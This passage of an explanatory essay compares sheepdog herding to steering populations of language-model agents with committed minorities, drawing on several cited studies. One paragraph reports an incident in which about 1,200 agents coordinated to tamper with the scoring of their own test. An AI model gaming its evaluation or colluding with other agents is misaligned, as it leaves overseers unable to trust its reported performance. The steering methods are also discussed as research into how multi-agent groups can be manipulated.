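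Cohesion is the closest match, since a committed minority relies on agents following the majority. In Dhayalkar's populations, where agents didn't follow the majority, the committed agents held their position, but the others mostly didn't adopt it.

Steering a population of language-model agents takes many more guides than herding does. One simulated dog could move a hundred sheep, and under the square-root law each guide handles more agents as the group grows, while a committed minority has to be a certain share of the population. If that share is 16%, a population of 10,000 needs 1,600 committed agents, or about 260 if they are in the best positions. Passaro and colleagues measured these shares at only one population size, so they may change in larger groups.

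A sheepdog works from the edge of the flock, but the edge of a network is the worst place for a committed minority because agents there have the fewest contacts.

Committed agents also have less choice than a guide has about where the group ends up. A guide can take a flock to any point in an open field, and the sheep have no reason to walk back. Committed agents can only move a population to an answer that the other agents will keep giving. The agents that returned to their original opinion on renewable energy were more like sheep strongly drawn to a gate.

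Newer models may behave differently. The experiments with committed agents used models ranging from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 mini (2025). Minegishi and colleagues tested later models, but without committed agents. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. That would make a population of them more cohesive, and also more likely to stay in whatever state someone had steered it to.

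Real agents also exchange more than single words. Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, and larger groups still developed stronger preferences. But Passaro and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working together to tamper with the scoring of their own test. Unlike agents in a naming game, those agents had a goal and could plan how to reach it.

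A closer test of shepherding would need an agent that watches such a group and keeps adjusting its messages to steer it. The planner in *Steering the Herd* does part of this, but its agents never reply, so they cannot share what they notice about the planner.
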